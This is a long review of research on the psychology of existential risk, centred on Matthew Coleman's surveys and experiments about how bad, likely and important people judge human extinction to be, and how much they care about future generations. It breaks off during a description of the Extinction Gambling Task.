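# Matthew Coleman's place in research on the psychology of existential risk

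## The research programme and Coleman's part in it

Matthew Coleman is an experimental psychologist at Harvard University. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Matthew Coleman* page, he studies people's beliefs about future generations, large-scale risks to society and the impact of charitable giving. Most of his work on catastrophe appears in two papers. For one, he and three co-authors surveyed people in the United States and China about human extinction. For the other, he joined a team that studied why people hesitate to warn of a disaster that will probably never happen. Both papers belong to a research programme that began at Oxford in the late 2010s, when three researchers asked the public a philosopher's question about extinction.

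Human extinction means the death of all humans, with no human ever living again. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) used nearly those words in their survey questions for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Existential risk is a wider term that covers any risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential, so a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count even if some people survived. The experiments in this programme deal almost entirely with extinction. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, motivates much of this research.

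The usual argument for that view relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coleman and colleagues give the example of choosing between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and the certainty of saving one. The gamble is better by this standard, because its expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives rather than 1. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that humanity's future could contain 10^16 lives or more. If so, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth ten billion lives in expectation. The argument assumes that it is good for new happy people to come to exist and that such a tiny probability should be given that much weight, and some philosophers reject one or the other.

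### The people and the institute

Lucius Caviola, an experimental psychologist who studies moral judgment, is the only person who co-authored the founding experiment and both Coleman papers. He is now an assistant professor in the social science of AI at Cambridge. He worked on the founding experiment with Stefan Schubert, who works on moral psychology and experimental philosophy, and Nadira Faber, then at Oxford and Exeter. Joshua Lewis came from the marketing department of New York University. Geoffrey Goodwin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had already worked with Caviola on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Christoph Winter, of ITAM in Mexico and Harvard, joined only for the warning paper and had earlier surveyed lay opinion on legal protection for sentient AI. Author lists do not show who designed which study,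 so one can only guess at each person's share from their training.

Coleman came to the subject as a doctoral student. He lists a neuroscience degree from Tulane and a psychology PhD from Northeastern University on his social media profile, and Maier still listed him as a PhD candidate in *Attitudes towards Existential Risk*, a guide for students last updated in October 2022. At Northeastern he also worked with the psychologist David DeSteno on empathy for future generations. "We seem to be under-investing in our collective future as a society," he told Nautilus for *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don’t Exist Yet* (2024).

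Alongside the research he runs a charity website, Giving Multiplier, as its executive director. Caviola and the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene created it out of their research on donors, as Giving Multiplier's *About us* explains, and grants from EA Funds and Founders Pledge help to pay for it. A donor picks any charity they like and gives at least 10% of the donation to a second one from a list of expert recommendations. The site then adds between 3% and 30% on top, according to *Giving Multiplier*, a short description on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence, how to do the most good.)

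Coleman is first author of the extinction paper, followed by Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin. He is second author of the warning paper, after Caviola and before Winter and Lewis. Schubert is not an author of either. Both first appeared as working papers from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, but the institute never lists Coleman as staff. Its publication list puts a star beside the names of its own people, including Caviola but not Coleman. Both working papers give Coleman's affiliation as Northeastern.

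The institute opened in 2018 and brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists to study how someone who wants to do the most good should choose among the world's problems. Its working paper series included a Northeastern student's paper because it was open to outsiders. The series also made findings public sooner. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) presented the extinction findings as the first working paper of 2024, two years before *Scientific Reports* published them in February 2026. The warning study, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), was number 15 in the same year's series. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, but its papers and research agendas are still on its website, in the hope that others will continue the work.

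### Parfit's question

The founding experiment took its design from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills 100%.

Nearly everyone will rank these outcomes in the same order, so Parfit asked which step is greater, the one from peace to 99% dead or the one from 99% to 100%. Someone who counts deaths must pick the first, which contains 99 deaths for every one in the second. Someone who cares most about humanity's future may well pick the second, because only that step ends it. Parfit thought the second step was much greater and predicted that most people would disagree.

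People cited that prediction for decades without testing it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, with three changes to the wording. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and they left the kind of catastrophe open. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome to 80%, so that participants would find recovery believable. If anything, that last change should favour Parfit's own answer, because the second step now covers the deaths of a fifth of humanity instead of a hundredth. This made the study a fairly hard test of his prediction that most people would choose the first step.

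The researchers first tested whether people think human extinction is bad. Of 183 Americans, 78% said it is. On seven-point scales, participants gave an average rating of 6.0 for how strongly extinction needs to be prevented and 5.4 for whether preventing it deserves funding more than areas such as education and health care do. Participants who expected a better future tended to judge extinction as worse (a correlation of 0.51).

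For the main study, the researchers recruited 1,251 British people through Prolific, a paid survey website, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Each participant ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and 100% dead last, about 83% of the control group, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted a participant as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between the second and third.

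The other four groups read altered versions. In one, the catastrophe struck the world's zebras. In another, it made 80% or 100% of people sterile but killed nobody. A third group read the original outcomes but was asked to remember the long-term consequences and reminded that humanity could recover from losing 80% of people but not from losing everyone. The last group read that humanity, if it survived, would go on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression, even after losing 80% of its people.

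The researchers repeated the whole study with 855 Americans. They also ran the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Risk reducers |
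|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people do not find extinction uniquely bad when nothing prompts them, as only a minority did in all three lay samples. With the utopian text, a clear majority did. Only the sterilisation result failed to replicate in the United States, where the rise from 19% to 29% just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Schubert and colleagues report 2,507 participants in total, but the four lay samples they describe add up to 2,485. Some of the test statistics they print for the British sample also seem to be misplaced, as the figure for zebras is identical to the American one. The raw counts printed alongside give stronger effects, so this does not affect the conclusions.

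### Why people answer as they do

Schubert and colleagues offer two explanations for the low figure in the control group. The first is that people feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the deaths, and near-extinction involves almost as many deaths as extinction. The second is that people don't think about the long run. The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to test the first explanation, and the reminder was meant to test the second.

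Participants were randomly assigned to the texts, so the differences between groups are effects of the text. It is harder to tell which part of the text caused them. Zebras may arouse less sympathy than people do, but people are also used to thinking about wild animals as species to conserve, and that habit alone could make the loss of the last ones stand out. Sterilisation removes the killing but also draws attention to children who will never be born, so both explanations may contribute to its effect. It is also the version with the weaker American result. The evidence for neglect of the long run is better, since the reminder added only what participants could have worked out alone and still doubled the share choosing the second difference in both countries. But about half of the British group and 61% of the American group still chose the first difference after reading the reminder, so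 forgetting the long run cannot fully explain their answers.

The utopia version changes more things at once than the other versions do. It makes the future long and very good, promises recovery where the reminder only called it possible, and adds that extinction would mean the loss of all human knowledge and culture. The researchers conclude from the gap between the reminder and utopia results that the quality of the future matters to people. It probably does, but the promise of recovery could account for some of the gap. One could also object that such a text steers participants towards an answer. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk given before the paper came out, conceded that it was "a very strong manipulation" and that a milder future might have persuaded fewer people.

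In the same talk, Schubert suggested that pessimism about the future might be a key reason people do not rate extinction as more important. Schubert welcomed this possibility because factual beliefs are easier to correct with information than moral convictions. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In an early study Schubert cited, people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, but the Americans in the published paper expected it to be about as good or a little better (4.5 on a scale where 4 means no change).

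Participants who did not rank extinction last never reached the main question. When an audience member asked about them, Schubert replied that online surveys always collect some odd responses. That may explain most of them, but a third of the Oxford students in the control group also gave an unexpected ranking, and 22% of the Americans in the first study had declined to call extinction bad. Some of the missing participants may believe that extinction is not the worst outcome. Including them does not rescue the case against Parfit's prediction. As a share of everyone in each British group, 19% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, 67% did in the utopia version, and 38% to 40% did in the other three.

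The risk reducers, who work to prevent extinction, answer the question very differently from everyone else, which shows that it measures a real difference between people. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the judgment may be a key motive for such work. But involvement in the field could as easily have led these participants to the judgment, since they came from the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where many of them will have already met Parfit's argument.

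### Doubts about the method, and later uses

The sharpest published criticism of this kind of research concerns a related paper, the population ethics study by Caviola, Goodwin and others. The Unjournal, a group that pays experts to evaluate research in public, commissioned two reviews of it, which Reinstein summarises. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that participants had no experience of choosing between whole populations and earned nothing for choosing well, so their answers might reflect moral intuitions or only what they thought it proper to say. The reviewer also objected to averaging the answers of people who disagree and then reporting what "people believe".

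Those doubts also apply to Parfit's question, which is just as hypothetical and which participants answered just as quickly. But the reviewer added that a flaw present in every version of a survey distorts the level of the answers, not the differences between versions. So the 2019 paper's finding that a reminder doubles the share is more reliable than its figure of 23%, which is not a sound estimate of the proportion of Britons who hold a settled view. The sample also calls for caution, since only 35% of the British participants were women. The repeat studies partly address this, because Americans and Oxford students gave the same pattern at somewhat different levels.

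Schubert (2019) drew a similar lesson in a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, describing lay views on the badness of extinction as "relatively unstable", partly because the questions are hard and partly because most people have never thought about them. The paper itself goes further and suggests that people who reflected more carefully might come to share Parfit's view. Its evidence is that participants with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a measure of the tendency to resist the first answer that comes to mind, were modestly more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is a correlation across participants, and the study did not show anyone changing their mind after reflecting.

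The paper has mostly served as a starting point for more research, much of it by the same circle. The Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) lists it as relevant work on catastrophic risk. Caviola, Lewis and Schubert are among the agenda's main authors, and Coleman is among those thanked for comments. One of its stated practical aims is to find out which moral arguments move people to give the long-term future its proper weight. It also acknowledges that better knowledge of human error could lower public support for policies that favour the long-term future.

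Coleman has built on the 2019 paper twice. The extinction paper rechecks the earlier estimate that 78% of people call extinction bad, then examines how likely people think extinction is and how much priority they would give to preventing it. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a research poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, examines why people want humanity to last. People may want this so that future people can have good lives, but Coleman and colleagues suspected that they also value humanity's survival for its own sake. In a first study, participants preferred a long human history with few people alive at a time, such as one million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter history.

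## How much people care about future generations

Coleman's research on future generations deals with three attitudes that are easy to confuse: moral concern for future people, a wish that humanity continue, and willingness to make sacrifices now. A person can have any one without the others. Someone who expects life in 2300 to be miserable might care a great deal about the people of that time and so hope nobody is born then. Someone else might like the idea of humanity lasting a million years but refuse to pay more tax for it.

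### Moral concern for future people

Coleman studied moral concern with Kyle Fiore Law and Stylianos Syropoulos, two social psychologists now at Arizona State University. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, with Coleman as third author, asked in *Moral Future-Thinking* (2024) whether future people belong to the moral circle, the set of beings a person thinks deserve moral concern. Across five studies with 1,652 participants, people felt less obligation and concern towards those in the distant future than towards those in the near future, and were less willing to help them.

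The drop was steeper for people close to the participant than for strangers, and steeper for humans than for animals or nature. This may be because time matters most where people feel attached, or simply because concern for strangers and animals starts lower and has less room to fall. Participants who imagined the future vividly felt more concern for it, and those who felt more concern were more generous towards future people. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), again with Coleman, similarly report in *A future beyond ourselves* that how people think about their own future predicts how responsible they feel for future generations. These are correlations, so they do not show that training people to imagine the future would make them more generous.

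How much people say they care about future generations depends on the question asked. *Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* (2026) reports that people give future generations lower moral standing than marginalised groups and nonhuman outgroups alive today. Yet Law and Syropoulos (2026) report that most Americans, whatever their politics, say they care about people living centuries from now. These findings can both be true, because participants in the second study could include future generations in their moral circle without leaving anyone else out. According to Good Good Good's *New study*, they saw a list of the next 50 generations, spanning 1,250 years, and marked how many belonged in that circle.

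Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) built a questionnaire to find people who care equally about every future generation. It has seven statements, each repeated for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) report that between 3% and 20% of Americans have this trait. But one of the statements is that we should reduce extinction risks and promote sustainable development so that future generations survive. People may agree with it because they want humanity to continue, so a high score for "intergenerational concern" can reflect that wish as well as concern for future people's welfare.

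Some critics of longtermism worry that concern for the future comes at the expense of people alive now. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) found in *Caring for present and future generations alike* that people who cared more about future generations also cared more about socially distant groups in the present. This is only mildly reassuring, because some people rate everything highly, and the questions did not prevent this.

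### Wanting humanity to continue

The long and short histories in the research poster by Coleman and colleagues contained the same amount of life. One million people at a time for 300,000 years makes 300 billion person-years, as does one billion people at a time for 300 years, and either total equals four billion lives if everyone lives to 75. The researchers also kept happiness equal, so anyone who cares only about total welfare, or only about average welfare, should have no preference. Participants preferred the longer history, so something besides the amount of welfare must matter to them, though not necessarily humanity's survival for its own sake.

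Caviola's own work suggests another explanation, which is that people dislike very large populations. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between happy civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 and, more weakly, ten million to one million, but they preferred one billion to ten billion. The median ideal size was 1.5 million, which is close to the population in the poster's longer history and far below the billion in the shorter one. A better test would use smaller numbers, such as a choice between 1,000 people for 300,000 years and 10,000 people for 30,000 years. People who mainly want a mid-sized population would choose the shorter history, while those who mainly want humanity to continue would choose the longer one.

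Participants may also have had other reasons for their preference. The shorter history ends in 300 years, which is soon enough for them to worry about their own descendants. If they pictured a violent end, it would kill a billion people instead of a million. They may also value things that need time, such as the growth of knowledge. The strength of the preference is hard to judge because the poster's abstract includes no sample size or effect size. Coleman and colleagues planned a follow-up to test whether people find more personal meaning in life when they know that humanity will last, but the abstract contains only the hypothesis.

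People might also want humanity to continue because they think it is good for happy people to exist. Caviola and colleagues found that lay people think adding a happy person makes the world better, although many philosophers find it intuitive that creating a happy person is morally neutral. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and to judge the addition of one more person. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, participants gave 5.06 when the new person was extremely happy and 3.08 when extremely unhappy. In a second study, with 369 people, adding a happy person seemed better when the world had been empty (5.64) than when it held ten billion people (4.74).

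One reader of *The psychology of population ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people asked about a new life tend to think of the parents and society instead of the new person. This objection applies less to the empty world, where nobody else is there to benefit.

These answers do not mean that people want humanity to continue whatever happens. In the same paper, participants thought that a world of extremely happy and extremely unhappy people would be better than no world only if at least about 75% were happy. The figure was about 62% when happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense. People seem to require a far higher proportion of happy people before they would create a world themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a related finding that people would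 push a button to create a new world only if it had, on average, roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one.

The Center uses such findings to argue that preventing the worst futures should come first. Caviola and colleagues point out that valuing new happy lives could instead be a reason to work on preventing extinction. Neither priority follows directly from the survey answers, because respondents judged which world is better, not what to do first.

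### Willingness to bear costs

Coleman's best evidence on costs comes from *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, a 2024 paper with David DeSteno that measured feelings, moral views and donations separately. In the first experiment, 399 participants read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging, either now or in 25 years. They felt less distress when the injury was in the future, by 0.23 standard deviations (d = 0.23). Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small.

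Coleman and DeSteno conclude that people expect Mary to feel the same pain in either year but care less about it if it happens in the later one. This may be slightly too simple, because participants in each of the first two experiments also predicted a little less pain for the future Mary (d = 0.15 and 0.14). Neither difference was statistically significant alone, but the difference would be significant if the two experiments were simply pooled. However, a further study that asked only about pain found no difference.

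In the second experiment, Mary had breathing trouble instead. The 672 participants again felt less distress for her if she lived in the future, but those who had imagined the future Mary agreed more strongly that future lives should count equally (4.33 against 3.81 on a seven-point scale). Participants then chose between treating three people now and 300 people in 50 years, and on average they leaned towards treating the three.

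Some of that preference may come from doubt about whether help will ever reach the 300. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 5,095 Americans, in which both distance in time and uncertainty lowered the value people put on saving a life. Together, the two can lead people to value saving one life today more than saving ten later. In both papers, though, other people go without help and the participants give up nothing themselves.

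In their third experiment, Coleman and DeSteno offered 2,448 people the chance to give up to $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works against air pollution, and keep the rest. Participants gave $10.50 on average when told that donations help people today and $9.89 when told that they help people 200 years from now. This small gap is limited evidence of concern for future generations, because the researchers carried out the decisions of only five people, so each participant had about one chance in 500 of losing any money.

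The researchers argue that lower empathy explains the lower donations, but participants reported their empathy after donating, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit what they gave. In a fourth experiment, picturing the future Mary's face and voice for 30 seconds raised empathy for her to the level people felt for the present Mary. Coleman told Nautilus that philosophical reasoning alone "will fall short, because we need to address the emotional component as well." The fourth experiment did not measure donations, and closing the empathy gap might not raise much money, since a clear gap in empathy went with a difference of only 61 cents in donations.

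Other researchers have distinguished less carefully between concern and willingness to sacrifice. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* uses one term for both valuing the welfare of future generations, which most people appear to do, and being willing to sacrifice one's own interests for them. In another paper, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) distinguish the two more clearly. They note that people agree extinction would be bad, but treat it as an open question whether this belief leads anyone to act.

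### Can appeals widen concern?

If concern for future people is weak, a short text might strengthen it. Law and Syropoulos (2025) raised the number of future generations people took into account by stressing how people are connected across time. The largest tests are the three experiments by Law and colleagues, with 8,775 participants in total.

One of their texts adapts a story by the philosopher William MacAskill. Participants imagine breaking a glass bottle on a forest path as a child approaches, and read that harm is equally bad whether the child cuts herself next week or in a century. They then read three longtermist principles and write about what they could do for future people. In the other version, participants imagine leading a government committee for future generations and write a speech based on the same principles. A control group reads nothing.

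In the first experiment, participants sorted 30 kinds of beings by how much moral concern each deserved, with no limit on how many they could rate highly. In the other two, participants divided 100 points of concern, so giving more to future people left fewer points for others. The third experiment took place in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The table shows the effects (d) compared with the control group.

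| Experiment | Text | Score on the concern questionnaire | Moral concern given to future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (US, unlimited concern) | Broken glass | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 1 (US, unlimited concern) | Committee | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 2 (US, 100 points) | Broken glass | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 2 (US, 100 points) | Committee | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 3 (five countries, 100 points) | Broken glass | 0.28 | 0.11 |

These effects are small. In the five-country experiment, the text raised the share for future generations from about 10 points to about 11, and the increase was statistically significant in only three of the countries. The extra points came mostly from family, friends and acquaintances. After the first experiment, Law and colleagues had suggested that concern for future people need not reduce concern for people today. It did when participants had a limited number of points to divide, although they gave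 no fewer points to strangers and people in need.

The committee results are the least reliable. Participants should have had an equal chance of being in each group, but only 28% and 26% of those who finished were in the committee group. Many others probably gave up on the speech, and those who stayed may have cared more about future generations to begin with. Far fewer people dropped out of the broken-glass version, but participants read that protecting future people is their moral responsibility and were then asked how much future people matter, so some may just have given the expected answer. Law and colleagues accept this possibility but point to earlier experiments in which such texts led people to give real money.

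They also present the points task as closer to real decisions, where helping the future takes time or money away from something else. But participants lose nothing by moving a point from a cousin to people in the 23rd century, so the task measures how they rank their concerns, not what they would give up. The earlier donation experiments are better evidence of that. Law and colleagues leave to future research whether the same texts would change how people divide real money between present and future beneficiaries.

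## How bad, likely and important people think extinction is

People who care about future people, or who want humanity to continue, have a reason to support work to prevent human extinction. How much they prioritize it may also depend on how bad and how likely they think extinction is, and on what else the money could do. Coleman and colleagues examined these judgments in five studies with 2,147 participants. They recruited the American participants through Prolific and the Chinese participants through Lucid, both online survey platforms.

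| Study | Date | Participants | What the researchers measured or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | July 2022 | 185 Americans | Badness, likelihood, required likelihood, spending |
| 1b | February 2023 | 143 Chinese | Badness, likelihood, required likelihood |
| 2 | March 2024 | 251 Americans | Badness, likelihood, ranking against other issues |
| 3 | January 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Experiment with unit asking |
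| 4 | March 2023 | 568 Americans | Experiment with training in expected value |

The Chinese data are probably the weakest. The researchers dropped 59 of 202 Chinese participants for failing an attention check, compared with 13 of 198 Americans in Study 1a.

### Badness

In each of the three surveys, between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. Fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and the rest chose "neither". The 2019 figure was higher, at 78%, but participants in that study could only choose between "bad" and "not bad".

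The format of the question affected answers even within Study 2, where 66% of participants called extinction bad, but 74% of the same people rated it above the midpoint of a scale from "not bad at all" to "extremely bad". So at least one participant in 13 did not call extinction bad but then rated it above the midpoint.

Participants thought the strongest reasons against extinction were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Most pictured a catastrophe with much suffering. They judged a painless extinction less harshly, but on average still considered it bad.

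### Likelihood

The median American put the chance of extinction at 5% in both surveys, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The researchers had expected lower estimates in China, partly because people in collectivist societies tend to be more optimistic about the future. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and the Americans in Study 1a estimated the risk over the next 100 years, while the Chinese participants estimated it over this century. In the control group of Study 4, the American median was 12%. That question listed nuclear war, asteroids, advanced AI and engineered pandemics as possible causes, so wording may matter as much as nationality.

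These medians are close to specialists' estimates. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, whose median estimate was 6% for this century. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave an average probability of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because lay estimates depend heavily on the answer format. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 Americans by an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism in July 2018, let participants type in any percentage. Their median estimates were 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. The 100-year figure equals the American median in Coleman's surveys. But the same post describes 2017 polls by Spencer Greenberg, who offered a list of options that included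 very small chances. Two of those polls, each with over 200 people, used identical wording but produced medians of 1% and 0.00001% for the next 50 years, a 100,000-fold difference.

One commenter on the post suggested that people who type "1%" often just mean "very unlikely". If so, it would be a mistake to read much into the finding that about three quarters of Coleman's survey participants put the risk at 1% or more. Many of the 395 participants commented, without being asked, that they rarely or never think about extinction. Yet the median confidence in the 100-year estimate was 65 out of 100.

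When asked a yes-or-no question, nearly a third of a US national sample of 1,409 people said they believe the world will end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a summary of research led by the psychologist Matthew Billet. In the 2018 survey, only 13% of people thought extinction within 100 years was at least as likely as not. But the two questions are about different things, because some religious believers see the end of the world as an event that God controls and that will turn out well, which is hardly extinction in Coleman's sense.

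All of Coleman's data are from 2022 to 2024. Estimates may have risen since, given the poll in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

### Priority

In Study 1a, 63% of participants agreed that reducing extinction risk "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general", although people can say this about many issues when they consider each one separately. The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and should spend 11%.

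Study 2 made them choose. Participants ranked eight issues from most important (1) to least important (8), and extinction came sixth.

| Issue | Mean rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
| Education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
| Law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Extinction risk | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Transportation | 5.86 | 1.41 |
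| Car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

Participants were split on how high a priority extinction is. The standard deviation of their rankings was 2.73, compared with about 2.29 if they had spread extinction evenly across the eight ranks. This means the answers must bunch towards the two ends, with some people ranking extinction near the top and a larger number ranking it near the bottom. But the mean and standard deviation together imply that at most 29% ranked it first, so the researchers are right that most people do not see it as the highest priority.

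This result seems to conflict with the 2019 study, in which Americans rated funding for extinction prevention as more important than funding for areas such as education and health care. Those participants compared extinction with the other areas as a group and did not have to rank them. People also worry about other problems without putting them first. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (2026) notes that most Americans are concerned about climate change but only a minority treat it as a top priority for government.

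To see whether people would put extinction first if they thought it more likely, Coleman and his co-authors asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. For 71% of the American and 64% of the Chinese participants, this threshold was higher than their own estimate of the risk, which implies that, by their own answers, preventing extinction should not come first at present.

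But 63% of the same Americans had agreed that it *should* come first. Since 63% and 71% add up to 134%, at least a third of the sample must have given both answers. Either they took "very highest priority" loosely when they agreed with the statement, or they had no settled threshold and made one up when asked.

The question is also hard to answer well, because whether a risk deserves the most money depends on both its size and how much the money would reduce it. A 1% risk that is cheap to remove may deserve a lot more money than a 30% risk that nobody can reduce, which deserves none. Participants weren't told how much the money would reduce each risk, so they had to make their own assumptions.

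### Two attempts to change people's priorities

Study 3 tested whether unit asking could lower the likelihood at which people would make preventing extinction the top priority, and whether their priorities would change as a result. Unit asking means asking about a smaller case first so that the larger size of the main case stands out. Researchers on charitable giving use it to counter scope insensitivity, the tendency to react too little to the size of a problem. In half of the conditions, participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. All participants then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world.

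Suppose someone chooses 40% for the city. That amounts to 400,000 expected deaths. With eight billion people in the world, a risk of just 0.005% gives the same number:

0.4 × 1,000,000 = 0.00005 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000

If only deaths counted, this person's threshold for extinction should therefore be 0.005%, and it should be even lower if future generations count too. The median threshold was lower among participants who had considered the city first, but not nearly that low. It was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group.

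Participants then weighed extinction prevention against healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction). The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the city group. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), even though the city group had set a lower bar for making extinction the top priority.

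In Study 4, one group of participants instead spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. One example was a volcano that would probably not erupt but could kill thousands, so preparing for it was worth the cost. Participants then did three practice problems, which 85% mostly got right, before the researchers told them to apply the method to extinction.

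The training had no detectable effect on the required likelihood (a median of 20%, against 22% in the control group) or on priorities (−0.69 against −0.68), but it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. As a result, the share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their estimate rose from 61% to 77%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The training may have made people think harder about the probability, or the volcano may have got them used to small numbers.

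### Are these priorities fixed?

In the abstract of their working paper, Coleman and colleagues describe people's priorities as "relatively fixed and hard to change by reason-based interventions". In the discussion section of the journal article, they more cautiously suggest fixed priorities as one plausible explanation among several. This caution is justified because neither experiment used a strong intervention to change people's priorities.

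In Study 3, 75% of the control group and 63% of the city group required a higher likelihood than their own estimate. So even if people set priorities by comparing their estimate with the likelihood they required, only about one in eight had a reason to change. If each of those people had moved up by one point, the average would have risen by 0.12, close to the actual difference of 0.10. The experiment can rule out a much larger response, such as a rise of three points each, but not a modest and sensible one.

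The problem with Study 4 is that two effects could have cancelled out. A participant who learned to take large stakes seriously should have given extinction more priority, but one who lowered their estimate of the risk from 12% to 5% should have given it less. Coleman and colleagues also mention that participants may not have applied the lesson to extinction, or may already have reasoned in roughly this way before the training.

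The best evidence against fixed priorities is the difference between the two control groups. Both consisted of Americans from Prolific who received no intervention, and the studies took place two months apart. The average leaned towards extinction prevention in Study 3 (0.54) but away from it in Study 4 (−0.68). That gap is about 0.85 standard deviations, compared with an effect of 0.07 for unit asking. The participants may have differed, but the questions did too. In Study 3, participants had just read about a risk that would kill the entire world population. If a change of wording or order can produce a gap this large, priorities are not fixed, even if an arithmetic lesson does not shift them.

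The evidence better supports the more limited claim that people's priorities depend only weakly on how likely they think extinction is. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, people's estimates of the risk had a correlation of about 0.18 with the priority they thought government should give it, so the estimates explain roughly 3% of the variation in priorities. Noisy answers would make any real connection look weaker, however. Billet and colleagues found a clearer link in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater danger and supported more extreme action, while those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. This suggests that beliefs about what would cause a catastrophe may matter as well as beliefs about how likely it is. But Billet's participants did not have to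 give up anything, such as hospital funding, to support action.

### Is expected value the right standard?

The high required likelihoods can look like a mistake when judged by expected value, which Coleman and colleagues use as a standard for how people should reason, not as a description of how they do. They point out that other standards exist. Some theories of rational choice allow extra weight for the worst outcomes, and the lexical precautionary principle puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of any amount of ordinary benefit. Both would tend to make extinction a higher priority, so they offer little defence of a 30% threshold.

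Other doubts support the public's view. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be* argues that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value only in certain scenarios, each of which rests on many assumptions. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson raises a more basic problem in *The unexpected value of the future*. If the possible values of humanity's future are spread out in certain ways, the future's expected value is undefined, and a theory that relies on expected value alone can't rank any real option above another.

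People may also have good reasons that the surveys missed. In Study 1a, 92% said that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly, and participants in Study 2 thought governments could do the most. But someone can believe that and still think the reduction would be tiny, that nobody knows which measures work, or that extinction is inevitable. The researchers acknowledge that they did not distinguish these views. They also did not closely examine whether people feel a stronger duty to those suffering now, as the lower concern for distant generations would suggest.

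The researchers also asked only about extinction in general, not about individual causes, and didn't compare it with catastrophes that would leave survivors. Researchers on *The End of the World*, a project at the Oregon Research Institute, plan to ask about both extinction and lesser global catastrophes, including what people would give up in other areas to prevent them.

### Decisions with money at stake

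Survey participants lose nothing by naming a foolish threshold, but the 157 participants in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) played for small sums of money. They made 100 choices between two lotteries. The safe lottery paid 1p half of the time. The risky one paid 10p with a probability of 47.5%, but had a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player could earn nothing more. Players kept their earlier winnings after extinction in the "keep" version and lost them in the "lose" version.

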